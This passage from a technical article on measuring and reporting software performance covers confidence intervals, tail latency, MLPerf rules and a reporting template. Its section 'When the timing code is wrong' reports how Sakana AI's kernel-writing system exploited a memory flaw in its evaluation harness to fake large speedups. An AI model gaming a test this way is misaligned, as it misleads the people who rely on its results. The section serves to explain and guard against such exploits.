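The speedup needs its own interval. The two means have margins of error of 6.3% and 1.0%. For independent measurements with small margins, the margin for the ratio is approximately √(6.3² + 1.0²) ≈ 6.4%, so the speedup is between about 1.37 and 1.56. "About 1.5 times faster" is a fair summary, but "1.46 times faster" suggests more precision than ten runs can give.

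The *bootstrap* makes fewer assumptions. A computer draws ten rounds at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, and calculates the speedup. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The averages alone are not enough for this, which is another reason to keep the raw times.

Hoefler and Belli also have a rule against publishing ratios without absolute values. Of the 39 papers in their sample that reported speedups, 15 left out the absolute performance of the base case. Readers of such papers can't tell whether a speedup of 1.5 saves five seconds or five hours, and they can't notice if the baseline was suspiciously slow. The comparison of vLLM-Lens with rival tools also leaves out the baseline's absolute performance.

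Averaging speeds can also give the wrong result. In an example from Hoefler and Belli, three runs of 100 billion operations each take 10, 100 and 40 seconds, so their rates are 10, 1 and 2.5 Gflop/s (billions of operations per second). The arithmetic mean of these rates is 4.5 Gflop/s, but the computer did 300 billion operations in 150 seconds, which is 2 Gflop/s. The arithmetic mean is too high because it gives the fastest rate a third of the weight, although the computer worked at that rate for only 10 of the 150 seconds.

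The harmonic mean, 3 ÷ (1/10 + 1/1 + 1/2.5), gives the correct answer of 2. For tokens per second, the easiest method is to divide total tokens by total time, which also works when the runs differ in length.

### Why p99 needs many samples

In a test of 100 requests, there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none takes longer than the true p99. The developer would need 299 requests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one that does.

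Estimating the p99 well takes far more requests. In a test of 1,000 independent requests, about ten should exceed the true p99, but it could easily be as few as 4 or as many as 17. The true value could lie anywhere from roughly the 18th-slowest request to the 4th-slowest, and the times of the slowest requests often differ several-fold. With 10,000 requests, usually between 80 and 120 exceed the true p99, which narrows the range considerably. Slow requests also tend to come in clusters, for instance when another program interrupts, so real tests need more requests than this calculation suggests.

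Microsoft's *Governance Overhead Benchmark* (2026) reports timings for the company's policy engine over 1,000 iterations. Going from 50 rules to 100 raised the median from 0.0119 to 0.0193 milliseconds, as expected, but the p99 fell slightly, from 0.0642 to 0.0629 milliseconds. Doubling the number of rules is unlikely to have made the slow checks faster, so the drop is probably noise.

The slowest 1% of checks can also take far longer than the p99 and raise the mean well above the median. In the same benchmark, a second kind of check, on how far one agent trusts another, had a median of 0.0101 milliseconds with 50 rules, a p95 of 0.0121 and a p99 of 0.0431. The reported throughput of 23,646 checks per second implies a mean of 0.0423 milliseconds, four times the median. If the throughput comes from the same 1,000 checks, they took 42.3 milliseconds in total, and the fastest 990 took at most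 13.2 of those. The other ten must have averaged about 2.9 milliseconds each, nearly 300 times the median. Developers who publish a p99 should also give the maximum and the mean.

### Testing the "under 0.1 milliseconds" claim

At least two sets of measurements from the Agent Governance Toolkit project are relevant to the p99 that Microsoft advertises. One is in Microsoft's benchmark file, BENCHMARKS.md, whose edition for version 2.1.0 dates from March 2026. The other is the *Governance Overhead Benchmark* from April.

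| | Benchmark file, March | Overhead benchmark, April |
|---|---|---|
| Iterations | 10,000 for most tests | 1,000 for most tests |
| Warm-up | None | 100 iterations, discarded |
| Machine | Windows 11 workstation | Windows 11, Intel Core i7 (13th generation) |
| Policy check alone, p99 | 0.049 ms (10 rules) | 0.032 ms |
| Full governance path, p50 | 0.103 ms | 0.069 ms |
| Full governance path, p99 | 0.347 ms | 0.416 ms |

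The policy check by itself meets the claim. According to the March file, timings can vary by 20% between runs because of shared infrastructure, but the check's 0.049 milliseconds could double and still meet the claim. The full path misses the advertised limit by more than a 20% variation can explain, with a p99 of 3.5 times the limit in March and 4.2 times in April.

The "full path" differs slightly between the two benchmarks. In April it was the policy check, the trust check, a check on the agent's privileges and an entry in a tamper-evident audit log. The log accounted for 0.047 of the 0.069 milliseconds at the median, so a company that buys a guard partly for its audit trail should expect the higher figure.

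Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* states that the published number covers only the policy engine, but also describes that number as the full overhead for a single agent running in one process. The second claim is true only if the agent's developer uses the policy engine without the audit log and the other layers.

According to the March file, its results include cold starts because there was no warm-up, but the p99 would barely show them. If the first 20 of 10,000 checks were very slow, they would make up 0.2% of the sample, all above the 99th percentile. But an agent that starts up, takes three actions and shuts down would have only slow checks. Its developer needs a separate measurement of the first few checks after a restart.

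People who use these agents would rarely notice the toolkit's overhead. In its overhead benchmark, Microsoft says a call to a language model typically takes 200 to 2,000 milliseconds. It puts the toolkit's share of the total below 0.04%, which is the median overhead of 0.07 milliseconds divided by the 200 milliseconds at the low end of that range. With the p99 overhead, the share is still only 0.2%. An agent that makes 50 model calls and takes 50 actions would spend 10 to 100 seconds on the calls and about 3.5 milliseconds on the checks.

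The April test ran inside one process, with no network and no file access, so its timings don't cover agents working together on different machines. For those agents, Microsoft tells users to expect 5 to 50 milliseconds per governed message, mostly for verifying signatures and for the network itself. This is 50 to 500 times the advertised figure. Fifty such messages would add 0.25 to 2.5 seconds, which a user might notice.

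Load can slow a guard down too. AI Agent Assembly's *PolicyService CheckAction RPC* measures a different runtime guard, which agents call over a network connection. With a single client, a check took about 0.08 milliseconds on average. When ten clients together sent 1,000 requests per second for a minute, the median was 0.144 milliseconds, the p99 was 0.803 milliseconds and the slowest of the 60,000 requests took 10.89 milliseconds. This p99 is about eight times Microsoft's 0.1 milliseconds, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the p99 includes a connection and competing requests, while Microsoft's figure covers only a rule check.

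Microsoft's *Governing MCP tool calls in dotnet with the Agent Governance Toolkit* words the claim more carefully, describing the latency as "often sub-millisecond" in local tests with sample workloads and advising readers to measure it in their own deployment. That wording is safe but vague. A precise version of the original claim would be that 99% of 10,000 checks against ten rules took less than 0.05 milliseconds on a Windows workstation, and that the full path had a p99 of about 0.35 milliseconds.

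### When the timing code is wrong

Repeating a measurement doesn't correct an error that the harness, the code that runs and times the programs, introduces every time. In February 2025 the Japanese start-up Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that uses language models to write GPU kernels. These are small programs that each carry out an operation such as multiplying two matrices. Sakana claimed its kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary PyTorch code.

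Sakana AI soon apologised. An update to the Hackster article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* quotes the company's statement that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code", which let it avoid the check for correct answers in a number of cases. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user had examined some of the kernels and pointed out the problem.

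The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab describes a common exploit of this type. The harness runs a trusted program to get the right answer, which stays in the GPU's memory. It then runs the new kernel and reads the result from the same memory. A kernel that does nothing leaves the right answer there, so it passes the check in almost no time.

*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) notes that Sakana had averaged its timings over 2,000 runs. An average over that many runs would have a narrow confidence interval, but the interval covers only random variation. It would not reveal an error repeated in every run, such as a kernel skipping the work being timed.

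Sakana's researchers later revised the work and built a stricter benchmark. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that loopholes in KernelBench had allowed fake speedups of 50 to 120 times. The researchers' new system achieved an average speedup of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks, which fell to 1.49 times after they excluded the flawed tasks.

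A few fake results can do this much damage because an arithmetic mean gives large ratios so much weight. In a set of 200 tasks, one kernel with a fake speedup of 100 raises the mean by about 0.5. Picking the fastest of many candidates makes this worse because a kernel that skips the work will usually beat one that does it. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents* dealt with this in Sakana's archive by reviewing the fastest supposedly correct kernel for each of 59 problems. If that kernel's speedup was fake, it moved to the next-fastest, and so on until one passed.

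Some of the tasks were faulty. According to the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, one kind of task ended with a step that turned every answer into ones, so a program could pass by returning ones without calculating anything. Lange and colleagues' benchmark therefore tests each kernel with several starting states and input settings, and times it in more than one way. They also tried their optimised kernels on input sizes not used in the optimisation, and the kernels lost some of their advantage on two simpler tasks.

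Ordinary bugs can make code look faster than it should, even though developers of safety tools don't usually face a program that searches for loopholes. The change in Transformers 4.54 that Dumas described made some code keep the activations for only the first text in each batch. Code with that bug has less data to copy and save, so it could look faster than correct code. Checking the shape and contents of the output after each timed run would catch the bug.

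A reader who can't run the code can still check whether a published time is physically possible. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab gives the example of multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on an H100. This requires about 137 billion operations, and the chip can do at most 990 trillion per second, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. Moving the data takes at least 0.029 milliseconds but can overlap with the arithmetic, so any reported time below 0.138 milliseconds must be wrong.

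The same check works for the 26-gigabyte language model. A library that generates one token per pass can't exceed the earlier figure of 77 tokens per second for a single sequence. A reader can check a published throughput against this limit, but not a claim of "8 times faster" without absolute times.

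## Which hardware, versions and settings to record

The 0.138-millisecond limit for that matrix multiplication applies only to an H100 working on 16-bit numbers. Readers need to know the GPU and the number format to calculate a limit, and much more to rerun the benchmark. Smaller speedups need more detail, because a change of driver might erase a 20% speedup but shouldn't erase a 44.8-fold one.

### Hardware

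A GPU's name is often too vague. NVIDIA has sold the H100 as a module for a special circuit board (the SXM version) and as a card for an ordinary PCIe slot. The SXM version can read about 3,350 gigabytes per second from its memory and draw up to 700 watts, while the original PCIe card can read about 2,000 and draw up to 350. With the 26-gigabyte model from the earlier example, a single sequence could get at most 129 tokens per second from the SXM version and 77 from the card. A developer who ran the same program on both could measure a 1.7-fold speedup that came only from the hardware.

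Memory size matters because it limits the batch size. Once those 26 gigabytes of weights are loaded, a 40-gigabyte GPU has 14 gigabytes left and an 80-gigabyte GPU has 54, so the larger one can process nearly four times as many sequences at once.

Administrators sometimes lower a GPU's power limit to save electricity or reduce heat. The chip then slows its clock whenever it would exceed the limit, which usually slows prefill more than decode because prefill speed depends on arithmetic. MLCommons, the industry consortium that runs the MLPerf speed benchmarks, gives an invented example in its *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* of an accelerator that processes 1,000 frames per second in its 250-watt configuration and 900 in its 150-watt configuration.

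Two GPUs of the same model can differ in speed too. Chips vary slightly in manufacture, so one may sustain a higher clock speed than another at the same power limit, and a GPU in a hot part of a rack may slow down before its neighbours. According to NAND Research's *MLPerf 6.0 Inference*, nine companies submitted results on AMD GPUs that came within 4% of AMD's own. Those companies prepared their machines carefully and chose which results to submit, so a rented GPU could easily differ by more. Developers who claim a speedup of 10% or 20% should run both programs on the same GPU and, if they can, repeat the comparison on another.

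When a model is too large for one GPU, several GPUs share it and exchange partial results. NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs, carries this traffic much faster than PCIe. The number of GPUs can change the outcome of a comparison even on one machine. The pending version of NNsight took about as long as vLLM-Lens on one GPU but 1.9 times as long on four. The speed of tools that save activations also depends on the connection between the GPU and main memory, which slowed DMI-Lib badly when it saved everything it could.

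The CPU affects timings most for small models and short prompts. It has to queue each operation for the GPU, and if the GPU keeps finishing before the next operation is queued, only a faster CPU or more efficient code will shorten the run. A runtime guard that only checks rules runs entirely on the CPU.

Storage speed affects loading and saving times. Reading 26 gigabytes takes about 9 seconds from a local drive at 3 gigabytes per second, and 130 seconds from a network drive at 0.2 gigabytes per second. A second load may be much faster than the first because the operating system keeps recently used files in memory.

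### Software versions

Software updates can make the same hardware much faster. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports that the throughput of its GB300 NVL72 server system rose by up to 2.7 times between two rounds of MLPerf through software alone. This is a vendor's best case, but it is larger than many of the speedups developers advertise for their tools.

Several layers of software can change a timing:

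- The driver lets the operating system control the GPU. It manages the GPU's clock and power, and limits which versions of CUDA will run.
- CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, comes with libraries of ready-made routines. A new release may use a different routine to multiply matrices of the same size.
- PyTorch decides which routines to call. It can also merge several operations into one, which saves trips to the GPU's memory.
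- The serving engine decides which requests to process together, and its default settings can change from one release to the next.

If a tool's installation instructions ask for "vLLM 0.20 or later", two people who follow them six months apart will probably get different versions of vLLM. Developers therefore need to record the versions they used, for the baseline as well as their own program. A release number is enough for a published package, but anyone who installs from source needs to record the commit.

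### Settings and load

The number format determines how many bytes the GPU has to move. Storing the 26-gigabyte model's weights in 8 bits instead of 16 would halve them to 13 gigabytes and double the limit for a single sequence from 77 to 154 tokens per second. Arithmetic gets faster only if the chip supports the smaller format. Frye (2025), in *How fast are LLM inference engines anyway?*, notes that 8-bit floating point needs NVIDIA's Hopper chips, such as the H100, and that 4-bit floating point needs the later Blackwell chips.

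Frye also measured the effect of prompt and answer length. He ran Gemma 3 27B on one H100 with vLLM, first with 128-token prompts and 1,024-token answers, then with the two lengths swapped. Throughput rose from about one request per second to about four, although the total tokens per request stayed at 1,152. Most of the work had moved from decode to prefill. Counting output tokens reverses the ranking, with about 1,024 tokens per second for the long answers and 512 for the short ones. A throughput figure is therefore of little use to readers without both lengths and the unit.

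Load has an even larger effect. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) quotes two MLPerf results for NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, a newer server system:

| Requests at once | Output tokens per second, total | Output tokens per second, per user | 90% of users wait less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 804 | 160.9 | 0.2 seconds |
| 1,536 | 48,929 | 31.9 | 9.2 seconds |

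Total throughput is 61 times higher in the second row, but each user waits 47 times as long for the first token and then gets text at a fifth of the speed. Quoting the throughput from one row and the wait from the other would describe a combination that nobody measured.

Prefix caching matters most in long sessions with an agent. NVIDIA (2026) describes an MLPerf workload in which the median session starts with about 30,000 tokens of context and reaches about 200,000 by the 300th response. Without a cache, the engine would reprocess nearly all of that text for each response.

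Developers with several GPUs also need to report how they divided the work. With four GPUs and a model that fits on one, they could split a single copy across all four or run four separate copies. Splitting the model usually reduces the time each request takes, while running separate copies usually gives higher total throughput.

Other jobs on the machine compete for its CPU, memory, disks and sometimes the GPU. On a shared cluster, users often can't see each other's jobs. Reserving the whole machine removes most of this interference, but the network drive may still be busy.

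### Details that look irrelevant

Even a careful list will leave something out. In *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!*, Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues (2009) tested whether gcc, a program that turns source code into machine code, produces faster programs with its O3 optimisation setting than with O2. They built the perlbench benchmark 33 times with each setting, changing only the order in which gcc joined the compiled files. Depending on that order, the O3 version ran between 0.92 and 1.10 times as fast as the O2 version.

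The researchers ran each version five times for every order on a lightly loaded machine, and the differences were repeatable, so random noise doesn't explain them. For five of the 12 benchmarks they tried, the order determined whether O3 appeared to help or hurt.

Environment variables had a similar effect. These are pieces of text, such as the user's name or home directory, that the operating system passes to every program. When the researchers added text to a variable that their small test program never used, the program's running time often changed by about 33% and once by almost 300%. The system puts this text in memory ahead of some of the program's working data, so longer text shifts that data to addresses that may suit the processor better or worse. Colleagues whose usernames differ in length could therefore get different times.

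Most of the effects were smaller. Changing the file order typically moved the O3 speedup by about 0.02 on one of the two processors and 0.08 on the other, which was older. Both processors are now obsolete, and the study included no GPUs. Details such as file order or the username could matter for short tasks like Microsoft's policy check, which takes a median of about 0.012 milliseconds on a CPU, but they probably don't affect a large matrix multiplication on an H100.

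Recording every detail wouldn't solve the problem, because nobody knows in advance which ones affect the timings. Mytkowicz and colleagues suspected that a feature of Intel's processor caused the file-order effect, but they couldn't check because Intel hadn't published enough about it. They recommend varying the set-up at random and reporting the spread of results. The developer of a runtime guard could rebuild the program between rounds and run it from different user accounts to see whether the speedup persists despite these changes.

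### How much papers disclose

Hoefler and Belli checked how well researchers describe their experiments. They took 120 papers published from 2011 to 2014 at three leading conferences, of which 95 had measurements that the questions applied to:

| Adequately described or provided | Papers out of 95 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | 79 | 83% |
| Compiler | 35 | 37% |
| Operating system kernel and libraries | 20 | 21% |
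| Code available online | 7 | 7% |

Most authors named the processor, but few described the software well enough for someone else to rebuild it. Mytkowicz and colleagues separately surveyed 133 papers from four other conferences and found that none with experimental results dealt adequately with the kind of bias the team had demonstrated.

Both surveys are more than ten years old and neither covers machine learning conferences, so the percentages may not apply to safety tools. Sharing code is more common among safety tools, since the ones discussed here are open source, but you can't tell from public code under what conditions a past measurement was made. For example, anyone can read the source of vLLM-Lens, but its developers didn't say which GPU they used for their main comparison.

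### Recording the conditions by machine

People forget to write things down and make mistakes when they do. Software can record most conditions automatically, although each common method has gaps:

| Record | What it identifies | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Commit hash | The exact source code of one project | Edits the developer hadn't committed; every other program |
| Lock file | The exact version of each package, often with a checksum | The driver, the operating system, the model and the hardware |
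| Container image digest | A complete set of files, including system libraries | The GPU, its driver and power limit, and any files outside the image |
| Environment script | The software and hardware present when it ran | Changes during the run; settings made inside the program |

A container image packages a program with almost all the software it needs. Its digest is a hash of the contents, so it always refers to the same image, while a tag such as "latest" can later refer to a different one. The image may include CUDA's libraries, but the GPU driver is installed on the host machine. Two people can therefore run an identical container on different GPUs with different drivers and get very different times.

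According to AMD's *Posts tagged MLPerf*, the company offers self-contained Docker images, public model weights and step-by-step instructions for repeating its MLPerf results, and names the GPU models they are for.

An environment script can be very short. This one works on Linux with NVIDIA GPUs and saves its output next to the benchmark results:

```
mkdir -p "results/$RUN" && cd "results/$RUN"
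git rev-parse HEAD                 > commit.txt
git status --short                 > changed_files.txt
git diff HEAD                      > changes.patch
pip freeze                         > packages.txt
python -m torch.utils.collect_env  > pytorch.txt
nvidia-smi -q                      > gpu.txt
nvidia-smi topo -m                 > gpu_links.txt
lscpu                              > cpu.txt
env | wc -c                        > environment_size.txt
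```

The `nvidia-smi -q` command prints the GPU's full name, driver, power limit and temperature. The last line saves only the size of the environment variables because their values often contain passwords and access keys, which developers could publish by accident.

The script records a single moment, and an idle GPU runs cooler and at a lower clock speed than one under load. For long benchmarks, developers should also log the clock speed, temperature and power about once a second. They should save the configuration that the serving engine prints at startup, because it includes the values the engine set automatically. They should also record the exact version of the model's weights, because publishers sometimes update the files without changing the model's name.

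### MLPerf's rules

MLPerf has strict reporting rules. As of May 2024, MLCommons required everyone who submitted a result to describe the system in a file with 35 fields, most of them compulsory. The compulsory fields include the CPU and accelerator models, the memory, the storage, the connections between accelerators, the cooling and the main software. Clock speeds are optional, and neither the driver nor the power limit has its own field. Submitters can mention overclocking in the optional hardware notes, as one of the sample entries does.

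Submitters must also state which number formats they used, where the starting weights came from and whether they altered those weights. They must supply the benchmark code and identify the other software needed to reproduce the result. They identify public code by a commit hash or tag, a publicly available binary by its name and version, and a private binary by a checksum.

MLCommons' *MLPerf Training* groups results by division and by availability. The Closed division requires the same model as the reference implementation, so that readers can compare hardware or software directly, while the Open division allows a different model. An "Available" system uses only parts that customers can already buy or rent. "Preview" and "Research, Development, or Internal" cover systems they can't yet get.

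Every submitter must then review at least one competitor's entry, and anyone who objects must cite the specific code and the rule it breaks. A committee that includes the submitters decides disputes, and it can waive problems that change performance by less than 2%. Competitors have the knowledge and motive to find unfair settings. However, companies can vote on objections to their own entries, and the committee's discussions are confidential.

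In 2026 MLCommons introduced MLPerf Endpoints, which tests language models through the same type of interface that customers use. Software does much of the checking. It requires measurements at 7 to 32 load levels, spread from low latency to high throughput, so companies can't submit only their best measurement. It also checks that the system met an accuracy target, that the completed and failed requests add up to the number sent, and that all the measurements used the same dataset. MLCommons' *MLPerf Endpoints* says every published measurement links to a report on the hardware, software and run.

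MLCommons' guidelines also cover how companies quote results after publication. A company must name the submitter, the benchmark version and the system in its main text. A footnote must give the division, the result's identifier, and where and when the company retrieved it. The company must label any result that MLCommons hasn't reviewed as "unverified", and it may not compare MLPerf results with results from other benchmarks. Anyone who breaks these rules has three business days to take the material down.

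A footnote in NVIDIA's announcement of its Endpoints results shows how useful this is. The company claims that Vera Rubin NVL72 has over ten times the throughput per kilowatt of the older GB300 NVL72, at a minimum of 50 tokens per second for each user. The footnote provides the numbers behind the claim:

| | Vera Rubin NVL72 | GB300 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 32 | 48 | |
| Requests at once | 1,024 | 48 | |
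| Power (kilowatts) | 100.89 | 60 | |
| Tokens per second | 41,414 | 2,210 | 18.7 |
| Tokens per second per accelerator | 1,294 | 46 | 28.1 |
| Tokens per second per kilowatt | 410 | 37 | 11.1 |

The last two rows are calculated from the others. NVIDIA's claim is correct on these figures, and NVIDIA chose the smallest of the three ratios. NVIDIA also discloses in the footnote that MLCommons had verified the GB300 result but not yet the Vera Rubin one. It calls the power "provisioned" in the text and "operating" in the footnote, and these could be different quantities.

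Even well-documented results may not be comparable. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) called the April 2026 inference results only partly comparable because NVIDIA, AMD and Intel had submitted different configurations, models and scenarios. Small differences may also be noise. In its training benchmarks, MLCommons drops the fastest and slowest runs and averages the rest, but still estimates an uncertainty of about 2.5% for image tasks and 5% for others.

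### A one-page report form

The form below fits on about one page. Safety tools don't need 35 fields or a review committee. The example, including its version numbers, is invented. It describes LayerLog, a vLLM plug-in that saves activations.

| Field | Status | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Essential | LayerLog saves activations 1.5 times as fast as Transformers |
| Tester and date | Essential | LayerLog's developers, 12 November 2026 |
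| New program | Essential | LayerLog 0.4.2, commit 5e1c09a7, no local changes |
| Baseline | Essential | Transformers 5.6.0, with a hook on the same layer |
| Model and number format | Essential | Llama-3.1-8B, revision 0e9e39f2, 16-bit (BF16) |
| Inputs | Essential | 2,000 different prompts of exactly 512 tokens; file and checksum in the repository |
| Outputs | Essential | One new token per prompt; residual stream after layer 16 for every prompt token, 8.4 GB in total |
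| Batch size | Essential | 64 prompts per pass in both programs |
| Other settings | Essential | Prefix caching off; model not split; everything else at its default |
| GPU | Essential | One H100 SXM, 80 GB |
| Main software | Essential | Driver 580.95, CUDA 13.0, PyTorch 2.11.0, vLLM 0.27.0 |
| Other jobs | Essential | None; whole machine reserved |
| What the timing covers | Essential | From the first prompt until all activations are on disk; loading timed separately |
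| Runs | Essential | 10 per program in random order, after one warm-up each |
| Median time and range | Essential | LayerLog 34.1 s (33.6 to 35.0); Transformers 52.3 s (51.7 to 53.9) |
| Median loading time | Essential | LayerLog 71 s; Transformers 19 s |
| Speedup | Essential | 1.53 (95% interval 1.51 to 1.55), without loading |
| Output check | Essential | Same new token for 1,998 of 2,000 prompts; activations typically within 0.5% |
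| Command and raw times | Essential | Script and log in the repository |
| Storage | Essential if timed | Local solid-state drive |
| CPU and main memory | Essential for small models and CPU tools | Two 32-core Intel Xeons, 512 GB |
| Number and linking of GPUs | Essential if more than one | Not applicable |
| Power limit and temperature | Optional | 700 W; 58 to 66 °C during the runs |
| Lock file and container digest | Optional | Both in the repository |
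| Second machine | Optional | Speedup of 1.49 on a rented H100 SXM |

A reader can use these entries to check, without a GPU, that the reported times are possible. The prompts contain 1,024,000 tokens, and a forward pass takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the total is about 16,400 trillion operations, which would take an H100 at least 17 seconds. Both programs took longer than that.

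The loading times also affect who should use the tool. Although LayerLog is "1.5 times as fast", a single job of this size takes 105 seconds in total with LayerLog and 71 with Transformers. LayerLog takes 52 seconds longer to load and saves 18 seconds per job, so its total time is lower only from the third job in a session.

Recording the storage used is essential because the programs write 8.4 gigabytes. On a network drive with a write speed of 0.1 gigabytes per second, writing the output alone would take 84 seconds. Both programs would then spend most of their time waiting for the drive, and the speedup would almost disappear.

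Recording the power limit is optional because both programs ran on the same GPU, so a lower limit would slow both, though perhaps by different amounts. It is essential for comparing times from different machines. The lock file and container digest are optional because the form already lists the most important versions, but they save a lot of work for anyone rebuilding the set-up.

### The cost for small projects

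Many safety tools have one or two unpaid developers, who could reasonably object that they would rather fix bugs than fill in forms. If reporting rules discouraged them from publishing any measurements, users would know even less.

But most of the form takes little effort. The script fills in the hardware and software, and the developers must already have chosen the model, prompts and settings to run the test. In the LayerLog example, ten rounds of both programs, including loading, take about half an hour on one GPU. The first benchmark takes the most work. Frye reports that answering a question about one configuration originally took a couple of days, mostly because of installation problems, but only 15 to 20 minutes once he had benchmarking software.

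The objection is stronger for very large models. Ten rounds with a trillion-parameter model could occupy several machines for hours, and a volunteer may have borrowed them for only an afternoon. Three runs are still useful if the developer publishes all the times and doesn't claim a precise speedup. Volunteers also can't be expected to test every rival tool on several kinds of GPU, but they can report which GPU they used and limit their claims to it.

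Developers who don't publish a speed figure don't need to fill in the form. "We wrote this because our old scripts were too slow" is a good reason to release a tool, and nobody needs to verify it. But a developer who advertises "8 times faster" is asking other people to choose software on that basis, and should be willing to spend half an hour of GPU time on evidence they can check.

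## When a second measurement confirms the first

With a complete report form and a public script, other people can rerun a benchmark, but their times will still differ a little from the published ones. D'Elia, Doudali and colleagues (2025), who chaired the checking of research software at the computer systems conference EuroSys, note in *Lessons Learned from Five Years of Artifact Evaluations at EuroSys* that even room temperature can affect a processor's clock speed. Somebody therefore has to decide which numbers should match, and how closely.

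### Repeating, reproducing and replicating

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that runs many computer science conferences, uses the word "artifacts" for the code, scripts and data behind a paper. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* has three terms for getting a result again:

- *Repeatability*: researchers can get their own result again.
- *Reproducibility*: an independent group can get the same result with the authors' artifacts.
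- *Replicability*: an independent group can get the same result with artifacts it developed itself.

The developers of LayerLog, the invented plug-in from the report form, say it saves activations 1.5 times as fast as Transformers. They test repeatability when they rerun their benchmark on the same machine a week later. A university group tests reproducibility when it runs their script on its own H100 SXM. To test replicability, the group would write its own benchmark, with its own prompts and timing code. Taken literally, ACM's definition of replicability would also require the group to write its own version of LayerLog, but the group would then be timing a different program.

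Repeating a test reveals random variation. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents try to speed up programs, the researchers timed the agents' finished programs again without changing them. They found that measurement noise alone gave a single run's score an uncertainty of about 1.5 points, and warned against ranking agents by differences of a few points.

Reproduction can also reveal that a result depends on one machine, but it repeats any error in the authors' timing code. Anyone who had run Sakana AI's original evaluation code would probably have got the same fake speedups. An independently written benchmark is much more likely to expose such an error.

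ACM swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" in 2020 to match usage in other sciences, so older papers use the two words the other way round (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020). ACM did not alter the papers it had already published, so readers need to check a badge's version number. Some conferences still use the old wording. CGO, a compiler conference, asks evaluators in its 2026 guidelines to check results with the authors' artifacts but calls the badge "Results replicated".

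The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines the terms differently. Reproducibility means getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions, often with "near bitwise agreement". Replicability means getting consistent results in a new study that collects its own data. Timings fit these definitions awkwardly because the times are data, and every rerun collects new ones. Recalculating LayerLog's speedup from the published log would be reproduction. The university group's run would arguably be replication, although ACM would call it reproduction. Stating who ran which code on which machine is safer than relying on either word.

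### Matching the time, the ratio or the order

The claim determines what a rerun has to match. A claim of "under 0.1 milliseconds" is about absolute time, so a rerun should use hardware like the developer's. "8 times faster" is about a ratio, and "faster than Transformers" is only about which is faster.

Converting absolute times from one machine to another is unreliable. Researchers studying the maximum clique problem (finding the largest group of points in a network that are all connected to each other) did this for more than a decade. They ran a standard program on their own machine, compared its time with the published one, and rescaled other people's results to match.

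Prefect and Prosser (2014), in *Empirical Algorithmics*, tested the method on three machines. Based on the standard program, times on one machine should have been 0.41 of those on the reference machine. They were 0.12 with one algorithm and 0.14 with another, so the rescaled times would have been about three times too long. The standard program was in C and the two algorithms were in Java, which may explain part of the error. But the times for another C program fell only to 0.62.

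### Whether speedups carry over

Ratios look safer because a faster machine should help both programs. The argument has three premises:

1. Both programs do the same work on the new machine as on the old one.
2. The new machine divides the new program's time by some factor *k*.
3. It divides the baseline's time by the same *k*.

If all three are true, *k* cancels out and the speedup stays the same.

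The first premise can fail when a program adapts to its hardware, as vLLM may do by choosing a larger batch size on a GPU with more memory. The second premise only defines *k*. The third fails most easily, because it requires both programs to benefit equally from the new machine's improvements.

Suppose tool A saves intermediate results and reads them back, while tool B calculates them again each time. For the same job, A moves 40,000 gigabytes and does 1,000 trillion operations. B moves 10,000 gigabytes and does 6,000 trillion operations. A GPU can calculate while it moves data, so each tool takes as long as the slower of its two activities. All of these numbers are invented:

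| GPU | Memory speed (GB/s) | Operations per second (trillions) | Time, A | Time, B | Speedup of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,000 | 200 | 20 s | 30 s | 1.5 |
| Everything doubled | 4,000 | 400 | 10 s | 15 s | 1.5 |
| Faster memory only | 4,000 | 200 | 10 s | 30 s | 3.0 |
| Faster arithmetic only | 2,000 | 600 | 20 s | 10 s | 0.5 |

The ratio carries over only to the GPU on which everything doubled. On the last GPU, even the order reverses.

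Prefect and Prosser found a real reversal. Their two algorithms, MCSa and BBMC, make the same search, but BBMC stores sets as strings of bits so that the processor can handle many members at once. These are the times for one of their test problems, brock200-1:

| Processor | MCSa | BBMC | Speedup of BBMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Xeon E5620 (reference machine) | 4.8 s | 2.4 s | 2.0 |
| Another Intel Xeon | 19.3 s | 15.4 s | 1.25 |
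| Intel Atom N280 | 17.5 s | 25.0 s | 0.70 |

BBMC was typically twice as fast as the other algorithm on the reference machine but slower more often than not on the Atom, so a researcher who owned only the Atom would have recommended the other algorithm.

GPU code can be just as sensitive. In *KernelBenchX*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran AI-written kernels on six NVIDIA GPUs and timed the PyTorch baseline again on each. The median kernel's highest speedup across the GPUs was 2.15 times its lowest, and in the worst case the ratio was 21.4. On the A100, 18% of the correct kernels were slower than PyTorch, compared with 76% on the L20.

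These percentages probably overstate the risk for a whole safety tool. The median speedup across all GPUs was 1.0008, so many kernels were close to break-even and a small change could reverse the order. Each kernel also does a fairly narrow task, whereas a library combines many operations that may respond differently to new hardware.

Larger performance gains are more likely to hold up when measured again. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested 740 known improvements to real programs, taken from three benchmarks for coding agents. Each benchmark has its own rule for deciding whether an improvement counts. The researchers ran every improvement three times on each of four types of cloud machine, with Intel and AMD processors first offered between 2019 and 2025.

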